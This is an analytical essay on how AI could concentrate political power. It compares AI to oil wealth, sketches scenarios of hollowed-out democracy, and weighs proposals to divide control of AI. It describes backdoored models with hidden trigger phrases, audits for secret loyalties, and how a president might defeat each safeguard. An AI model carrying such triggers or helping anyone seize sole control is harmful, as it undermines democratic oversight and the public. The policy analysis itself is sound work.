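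The best objection comes from the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq, which suggest that winning battles does not secure cooperation. One reader argued that no practical number of robots could protect mines and factories from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel it. A government that shoots protesters may therefore end up having to occupy its own country. Another reader answered that a ruler whose robots dig the ore and build more robots does not need anyone's cooperation. The two disagree mainly about how soon the economy could run without people, and how brutal a ruler would be in the meantime.

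### Governments that live on oil

For decades, oil has let some rulers pay for an army and a civil service without taxing their people, who then have less reason to demand a say in how their rulers spend the money. AI might reduce a government's dependence on its people further.

Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil, so the table above doesn't cover them. The political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and reported in 2001 that the more a country depended on oil exports, the less democratic it was. He suggested that oil governments tax little and hand out a lot, spend heavily on internal security, and keep people out of the industrial and service jobs where they might organise. In *The Oil Curse* (2012) he estimated that since 1980 oil producers in the developing world had been 50% more likely to be autocracies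 than countries without oil.

The Gulf monarchies fit this account well. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, who do most of the work and have no political rights. Citizens get free services and well-paid government jobs, and the government needs neither their taxes nor much of their labour. Kuwait's elected parliament dates from the 1960s, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

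Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing oil states with other states proves little. The Gulf had hereditary rulers before it had oil, and a weak state may rely on oil because it has nothing else to tax. Using data back to 1800, they compared each country before and after it came to depend on oil and minerals. They found no sign that this dependence promoted dictatorship, and if anything a slight tendency toward democracy.

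Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that treating the long period as a whole obscured a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies pumped most of the developing world's oil and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the wells, and oil made a move to democracy less likely only after that, from about 1980.

Andersen and Ross seem to be right, because the theory was always about money in the ruler's hands, and rulers had much less of it before the 1970s. But its supporters narrowed the theory after a contrary result, which warrants some suspicion, and the narrower version rests on a few decades of evidence. It also concerns whether dictatorships become democracies, not whether oil brings down existing democracies.

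There is less evidence on that second question, which matters more for the United States, and the evidence is mixed. Venezuela had held competitive elections for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. High oil prices then helped him reward supporters while he took control of the courts and the electoral authority. But oil had probably helped Venezuela's democracy survive its first decades. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil money can make the rich less afraid of elections, because the government can pay the poor without taxing the rich.

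Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, when it already had independent courts, a professional civil service and more than fifty years of universal suffrage. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax, saves the money in a fund invested abroad and normally spends only the fund's expected yearly return of about 3%. Norwegians pay high taxes, including 25% on most purchases, so the government still answers to taxpayers. Nord and colleagues rank Norway among the three most democratic countries in the world. One country can't prove much, but Norway is the closest match to the United States in the order of events, since both were rich democracies before their windfalls.

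### From oil to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the oil argument to AI. Companies and governments pay for schools and hospitals and treat people decently partly because educated, healthy people produce more. If AI does the work instead, that reason disappears, much as it does for a ruler with oil revenue. Drago and Laine expect companies to replace junior staff first and work upwards, until a few owners and officials have no economic reason to invest in anybody else.

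*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that the economy, the state and culture have served human interests partly because they depended on human work and choices. As AI replaces people in all three, the changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn their money from AI lobby for rules that suit AI, and a government funded by taxes on those companies has less reason to listen to voters. None of this requires an AI to plot against anyone or a person to seize power. In the end even the officials and owners at the top might not be in control, unlike in oil states, where the rulers benefit.

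AI is more dangerous than oil because it could replace the people a ruler depends on. A ruler with oil money still needs human guards. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues in 1978, but he fell after oil workers went on strike and the army declared itself neutral early the next year. A ruler with automated oil fields and automated soldiers would not have faced either problem. Oil also leaves most other work to people. Only a small part of Norway's workforce is in the oil industry, and the country's schools, farms and army all depend on people who could stop working.

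Other differences make AI less dangerous than oil, at least at first. Oil usually belongs to the state, while the profits of AI go to companies, so an American government would have to tax them. It would depend on a handful of very large companies for revenue, which would give them a great deal of influence but also keep the money out of the president's direct control. AI companies also need customers, and for now most of these are businesses that sell to ordinary people, whereas an oil state can sell its oil abroad while its own citizens stay poor.

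Dunning describes how oil wealth made elections cost the rich less in taxes, because the government owned the money. An AI windfall would not automatically do the same. If the owners of AI companies kept the money, voters who had lost their jobs would have good reason to demand heavy taxes, and the owners would have good reason to fear elections, as Garfinkel expects. Norway's parliament passed its high tax on oil profits when the country still needed most Norwegians' work. Congress would have to pass a similar tax before the United States stopped needing most of its workers.

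### Elections that decide little

Power could concentrate without any breakdown that Przeworski and Limongi would have counted. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on coups, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that she expects AI progress could leave a few companies and governments far more capable than everyone else, as if their staff had suddenly grown a hundredfold. They would use the advantage to make deals and turn public opinion against opponents, and would not need an army of robots.

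In her example, the United States still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that are run by the big technology companies and favour candidates friendly to them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising larger payments from the state, and people are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape public opinion on questions such as whether AI systems deserve rights.

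Qureshi objected that people who had fought for the vote would be outraged to lose it. Hadshar agreed, and said she did not expect anyone to take it away. Qureshi also suggested that people would distrust what AI told them. Hadshar answered that events might move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. She worried less about the general public than about journalists and the Supreme Court, who check the powerful and would also depend on AI. She accepts that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome and so has a reason to resist it. She also accepts that AI might help a majority to organise, but the same tools would help its opponents.

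Some evidence suggests that AI already weakens accountability in states that hold real elections. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six AI systems from the original idea to the present, including licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a police platform in China that combines personal data. They found many of the same features that help authoritarian control in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between political systems. Rules against misuse were weak, and staff ignored the procedures that were supposed to keep a person in charge.

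Systems under a single executive authority often escaped formal oversight. Systems spread among many agencies and companies also escaped it, because no one was clearly responsible. Sania and colleagues chose six cases with plenty of public documents in English, so the sample can't show how common the problem is. These cases do make Hadshar's account more plausible, since oversight failed without any government having to abolish anything.

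Her scenario requires far more automation than exists. Elections in 2026 still went against the AI industry in some places, as Ohio's votes on data centres showed. But if the change came, the usual statistics would not show it. If a country held fair elections every four years for fifty years while a few people made the important decisions, the bottom row of Przeworski and Limongi's table would count those years as democratic survival. V-Dem might do better, because it asks whether elected officials really hold power, but its experts would have to notice that they didn't, perhaps while relying on AI systems for their information.

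Qureshi's last objection was that bad regimes eventually fall, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did. Hadshar answered that both had rivals. Other states conquered Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long and visible competition with countries that ran things differently. A state that dominated the world would have no rivals to bring it down.

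## Proposals to keep control of AI divided

If no foreign state could bring down the government of an AI-dominant country, others would have to restrain it, and they would need the means to do so before it took the lead. Researchers have proposed four main ways of dividing control. Governments could keep several AI developers in competition, run one project jointly with other democracies, require AI that refuses unlawful orders, or give outsiders access to the models and the right to inspect them. A president who wins a fair election, has a majority in Congress and wants sole control of the AI would be the hardest test for any of these proposals.

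### Several developers instead of one

Some people want the American government to merge the leading companies' work into one project, as a congressional commission recommended in 2024. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mainly because it would concentrate power.

Rival companies are the outsiders best able to recognise wrongdoing at a leading laboratory, and they have a motive to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up with one another, which spreads the technology. The White House could become very close to a single merged project, but not to all of five separate ones. A merged project's charter could require it to sell access and forbid it to lobby, but these policies would be easier to reverse than competition. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a project from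 ignoring its charter once it was powerful enough.

The usual arguments for merging seem weaker to them than they first appear. A single project would end the race between Western companies, which might leave more time for safety work, but regulation could slow that race too, and companies also compete to look responsible. Pooling American chips might lengthen the lead over China, which would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage, but China might merge its own projects in response or blockade Taiwan. A merged project would have fewer computers to defend against thieves and better government protection, but it would also be a more tempting target.

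Hadshar and Davidson hold this view with little confidence. It might be wrong if the government could protect one project from Chinese spies but not five, or if China lacks the chips to respond to a merger. They also put the chance of disaster from AI that escapes its makers' control below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% might reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for slower development. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

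They don't accept that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two companies can both make a profit. To stop the leader from pulling away, a government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell competitors the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, competitors would then be about a year behind. If AI researchers sped this up to tenfold a month, competitors would be a month behind, though a month might then matter as much as a year does now.

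If several companies develop AI, each controls its own models and can refuse to sell them. This division guards against a company executive who wants to seize the state, but does little to stop a president, who can buy from whichever companies agree to sell.

The government could also undo the arrangement fairly easily. Its own officials decide whether to challenge mergers, and it can take over companies very quickly if the law already allows it. On 26 December 1917 Woodrow Wilson signed a proclamation that put most of the country's railways under federal control two days later. He relied on a clause in an army spending act that Congress had passed the year before. The companies got their railways back in March 1920.

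### A project run by several democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeys. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm every other state. In that case, Forethought would prefer several governments on the board to one, so that if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it.

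Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, which is meant to make it easier for China to join. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project.

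Votes would depend on investment:

| Who | Share of the investment |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep the project's rules | 10% |
| Later members, including companies, which get no vote | 23% |

The United States could therefore take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what the AI is trained to obey and when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The project would put half its data centres in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. It would also encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that six would have to agree to unlock them. These precautions are there in case the United States tries to take over the project after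 it succeeds.

Forethought wants each country's votes to be fixed because AGI might let a country raise its population very quickly, perhaps by adding digital people. If every person had a vote, the fastest-growing country could take control. One vote per country has a different problem, because about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought acknowledges that votes fixed today could become badly out of proportion later.

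It also argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators, and the leader in the middle of a group is less likely to want this than one picked at random. If each of the nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be about one in 1,100. The real chance would be higher, because democracies often weaken at the same time.

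The bigger problem is that this argument assumes equal votes. With 52% of the votes, the American government can win any majority vote alone, so the safeguard depends on the rule for major decisions. Forethought's summary of the plan requires the founders' consent, but its draft treaty mentions only two thirds of the votes. If companies bought all of the last 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to amend the treaty by itself. Forethought expects many of the plan's details to be wrong, and this one is easy to correct by writing the founders' consent into the treaty.

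### The Intelsat precedent

The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global communications satellite system. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, explain why the United States shared a technology it could have developed alone. John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race. His government also feared that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would build a system that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company under some government influence, to work with foreign partners. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim terms. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

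The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. MacAskill and Hadshar give the American share as 60.1%, which is probably a slip. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, so the American share could fall to 83% of its original size. Starting from 61%, it would fall to 50.6%, close to the minimum of 50.5% that MacAskill and Hadshar report. It would fall to 49.9% if it started at 60.1%.

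On fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and large contracts, the United States needed 12.5 points from other members, so it could not act without some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell after sixty days to 8.5 points, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had together, so the European members could delay the United States but not block it for good. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

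The Europeans accepted this because it was temporary and they expected the American lead to shrink. The governing committee had to report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969, with the aim that they take effect a year later. But another article kept the interim terms in effect until new ones replaced them, so the United States would keep its majority for as long as the talks lasted. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, more than three years late.

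The United States gave up a lot in the 1971 agreement. Under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), no board member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others shared any excess equally. A decision needed the support of either at least four members with two thirds of the votes, or all but three members, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could block the first route with its 40%, but on a board of about twenty, seventeen members could outvote it by the second. Comsat also lost management of the system.

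The Americans had reasons to accept this that might not apply to AI. Other countries had to build ground stations or let someone else build them, and the United States wanted to impress the developing world with its generosity during the Cold War. American negotiators also expected to lose influence later and mainly wanted control over the early choice of satellite. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that if American dominance grew over time, Washington might be less willing to accept a similar arrangement. An AI-dominant United States would be in that position when the talks on permanent terms were due. Forethought's draft treaty sets the deadline at 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever is earlier, but has no rule for what happens if the talks fail.

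### Whether the strongest member could leave

The United States, like any other member government, could have left Intelsat at any time on three months' notice under the 1964 agreement. The 1971 agreement kept that notice period, according to the text of its withdrawal article on the website of JAXA, Japan's space agency. A country that gave notice lost its votes at once and still had to pay its share of earlier commitments. The United States stayed partly because it had little to gain by leaving.

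Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Governments generally accept that a country can't leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it, but no court could force an AI-dominant state to stay. American presidents have also ended treaties without asking the Senate. So the members would have to rely on the locked weights and the shutdown switches.

Those would be real obstacles, but half the data centres would be on American soil, where the president could send soldiers. A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so whoever held the building might be able to copy them unless special hardware prevented it. The other founders could retaliate by cutting off supplies, and the Netherlands would matter most because ASML, a Dutch company, makes chipmaking machines that nobody else can yet replace. But MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States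 might no longer depend on those supplies once it owned enough chips to build AGI.

The coalition also brings back the danger that Hadshar and Davidson saw in a single project. The coalition would have a monopoly on the best AI, so no competitor could notice if its managers misused the AI. Forethought lists concentrated power among its main hesitations about its own plan.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

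O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that an AI agent working for a government should obey its users only within the law. It would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order. Earlier scholars imagined translating laws into computer code, which works only for simple rules. Today's models can read ordinary legal texts, so developers could train them to follow the law as written. The paper also proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies.

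Machines trained to refuse an order to close Congress would restore part of the check that automation removes, because those carrying out the order could again refuse. In one way, their refusal might be more reliable than a soldier's. A president can promise to pardon soldiers who commit federal crimes for him, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents themselves have broad immunity for official acts. A soldier who no longer feared punishment might obey, but a machine's refusal would not depend on that fear.

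It is much harder to say who decides what is lawful. Suppose a president orders automated police to close a city's polling stations and cites an emergency law. One appeals court has ruled that the law allows this, another that it doesn't, and the Supreme Court has not taken the case. If the AI relied on its own reading of the law, the engineers who trained it would influence who wins the election. If it relied on the government's lawyers, it would restrain the president very little. In February 2025 Trump ordered that his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law bind everyone in the executive branch.

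The AI could follow the courts instead, but courts take time. Judge Lin took 27 days to block the measures against Anthropic, and the Supreme Court ruled on Truman's seizure of the steel mills after 55 days, while voting lasts one day in most places. The AI's conduct while it waits for a ruling therefore matters most. A sensible rule would be to refuse any action that cannot be undone while its legality is in serious dispute, and otherwise to carry on. Under this rule, the AI would follow a disputed order to delay a pension, because the government can pay it later, but would refuse one to disrupt voting, because the election could not be rerun under the same conditions.

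Even that rule has a drawback, since anyone with a plausible lawsuit could freeze the government's machines in an emergency. The rule would probably work better if it applied only to a short list of domestic acts, such as arresting legislators or judges, stopping an election, firing on civilians or defying a final court order. Outsiders could also test compliance with a short list more easily than obedience to the whole law.

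The law can also change. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The police had already arrested the Communist members or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall. An AI trained to follow the law might have judged the vote invalid under those conditions, but otherwise it would have enforced the laws the cabinet went on to make. Developers could instead train the AI to follow the law as it stood on a certain date, but then voters would lose the power to correct bad laws by electing a new legislature.

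American law gives some protection because amending the constitution requires the agreement of two thirds of each chamber of Congress and three quarters of the states. But the Supreme Court decides what the constitution means, and Congress sets the number of justices by ordinary law. A president with a friendly majority in Congress could add justices who share his interpretation.

He could also change the AI instead of the law. Whoever holds a model's weights can retrain it, so it will keep refusing only as long as someone else controls the training. Since the Washington ruling against Anthropic, suppliers have also had less reason to build in refusals.

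Law-following AI would not prevent abuses that are legal, such as selective tax audits of a president's opponents. Each audit might be lawful, so an AI that checked them one at a time would have no reason to stop.

### Inspection and shared access

Forethought's paper on coups recommends that AI companies let several independent groups test whether their models follow the published rules. It also recommends that companies check their models for secret loyalties, and tell outsiders what the models can do and how the companies are using their computing power. It recommends that governments make these measures compulsory through contracts and laws. Its abstract also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

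Ordinary tests are a poor way to find a secret loyalty. Someone could train a model to behave well unless it received an eight-word phrase. If each word could be any of 10,000, there would be 10³² possible phrases, far too many to try. So Forethought wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the model. They might find the examples that taught the model its trigger without guessing the phrase.

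Executives could defeat such an audit by changing the code after the auditors had seen it. Forethought therefore wants security strong enough to stop the company's senior managers from tampering. A company could, for example, require two people from different departments to approve every change to the training code, so that a chief executive could not make one alone. But if AI systems did most of the engineering and obeyed the chief executive, they might give both approvals.

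Inspection leaves the company in control of its models but lets more people know what is in them. Inspectors can't stop anything themselves, but they can tell a regulator, a customer or a newspaper, and someone else must then refuse to buy or use the model. Inspection therefore works well against a company that has to sell to people who care about the results, but less well against a president who already knows what the model does and wants it for that reason.

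Giving other branches of government access to AI would help more. *Liberty by Design*, an online book on governing with AI, warns that Americans should assume they will one day elect a would-be tyrant. It argues that new laws won't be enough against a president whose officials have superintelligence, and proposes that Congress and the courts use AI for oversight, with people still in charge.

A congressional committee with a good model could read every contract that the Super Intelligence Force influences, which its staff could never do. But officials could withhold the contracts, as they withheld the size of the atomic stockpile from Senator Symington. Congress can also give up its own expertise. From the 1970s, experts at its Office of Technology Assessment wrote reports on subjects such as nuclear war. The new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995 to save about 20 million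 dollars a year.

On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said his company would match this. On 29 September, other large companies made a similar promise in the White House accord. It is unclear how much any of these companies has done since then to keep its promise.

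| Safeguard | How far it had got by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI, and in looser form by everyone who signed the accord, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Possible under the accord, whose signatories promised to check that models behave as intended |
| Access for several institutions | Voluntary, with federal staff testing some models before release and Anthropic choosing its own partners for Mythos |
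| Several independent suppliers | Partly in place at the Pentagon, which has excluded Anthropic |

A company that had kept its promise could name its evaluators, describe what they are allowed to see, and let them publish without its approval. The freedom to publish matters most, because an evaluator who reports only to the company's board can help an honest board control its staff but can't warn anyone else if the board is dishonest.

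### A president who controls Congress

Suppose a president takes office on 20 January with a majority in both chambers, and all four arrangements are in place. He wants sole control of the best AI. Past takeovers, court cases and laws give some idea of how long each arrangement would delay him, though the figures are rough guesses.

| Arrangement | What he would have to do | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
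| Several developers | Take over the companies, under an existing law or a new one | Days to a few months |
| Coalition project | Seize the American data centres, then copy the weights or train a new model | Days if he can copy them, otherwise about six months to two years |
| Law-following AI | Retrain the models, or change the law and the courts | Weeks if he can retrain them, otherwise up to four years |
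| Inspection and shared access | Dismiss the inspectors and cancel their access | Days |

Having several AI developers would delay a president least if a law already allowed him to take them over, as one did for Wilson. Without such a law, he would need Congress, which can move quickly when it is frightened. The Patriot Act, a long and complicated security law, was in force 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the Senate he would need 60 votes, or enough senators willing to abolish the filibuster. He might not bother with a takeover, because he could get most of what he wanted by buying from every company and forbidding them to sell their best models to anyone else.

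The coalition is the only arrangement that gives a veto to people an American leader can't dismiss, such as British or Japanese ministers, whose voters would reward them for standing up to him. He could still start a new national project with the chips, engineers and private data centres in the United States. That would take months at least, and probably longer if foreign engineers left and chip suppliers stopped deliveries. The delay would be much shorter if the United States were already far ahead, because he would need less from its partners.

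Whether law-following AI delayed him would depend on who controlled the training. If the weights were in an American office, his appointees could order a new version that put his instructions first. If the coalition held them, he would need five other founders to agree to any change to what the AI obeys, and Forethought's draft treaty would forbid making the AI loyal to one country or person. Each proposal is weak alone here, but the other founders' veto would protect the AI's refusals of illegal orders from being trained away, and those refusals would make it harder for him to use the project's machines against the partners.

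A president who couldn't retrain the models would have to change what counts as lawful. In February 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the Supreme Court, which had been striking down his laws. His party held more than three quarters of the Senate, but in July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it. Roosevelt got a friendlier court anyway by filling vacancies, and had appointed seven of the nine justices by the summer of 1941. A president who wanted a compliant court could therefore need a full term to get one, unless his majority in Congress was more obedient than Roosevelt's.

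Inspectors of AI models would hardly delay a president. If he can dismiss agencies' independent inspectors, as Trump did in 2025, he can easily remove model inspectors who have only a contract. But dismissing them at the start of his term would publicly warn senators, judges and foreign partners while they could still act. Without model inspectors, secret changes to a model would give no such warning.

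The president could work on every obstacle at once, so the delays would mostly overlap and the longest would matter most. To be useful, it would have to last until voters could replace his majority. The next congressional elections would come about 21 months after his inauguration, and the new members would take their seats two months later. Only the coalition and the courts might delay him that long, and a hostile Congress would still need some way to make the AI obey its laws.

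A serious democratic objection is that the same obstacles would delay a president whom voters had elected to stop the AI from spying on them, and eight foreign governments would have a say in whether he could. An honest president could probably persuade six founders to end a surveillance programme more easily than a would-be dictator could persuade them to give him sole control of the AI. But that depends on the other founders remaining democracies too, and they would know that the most powerful country in the world might leave the project.
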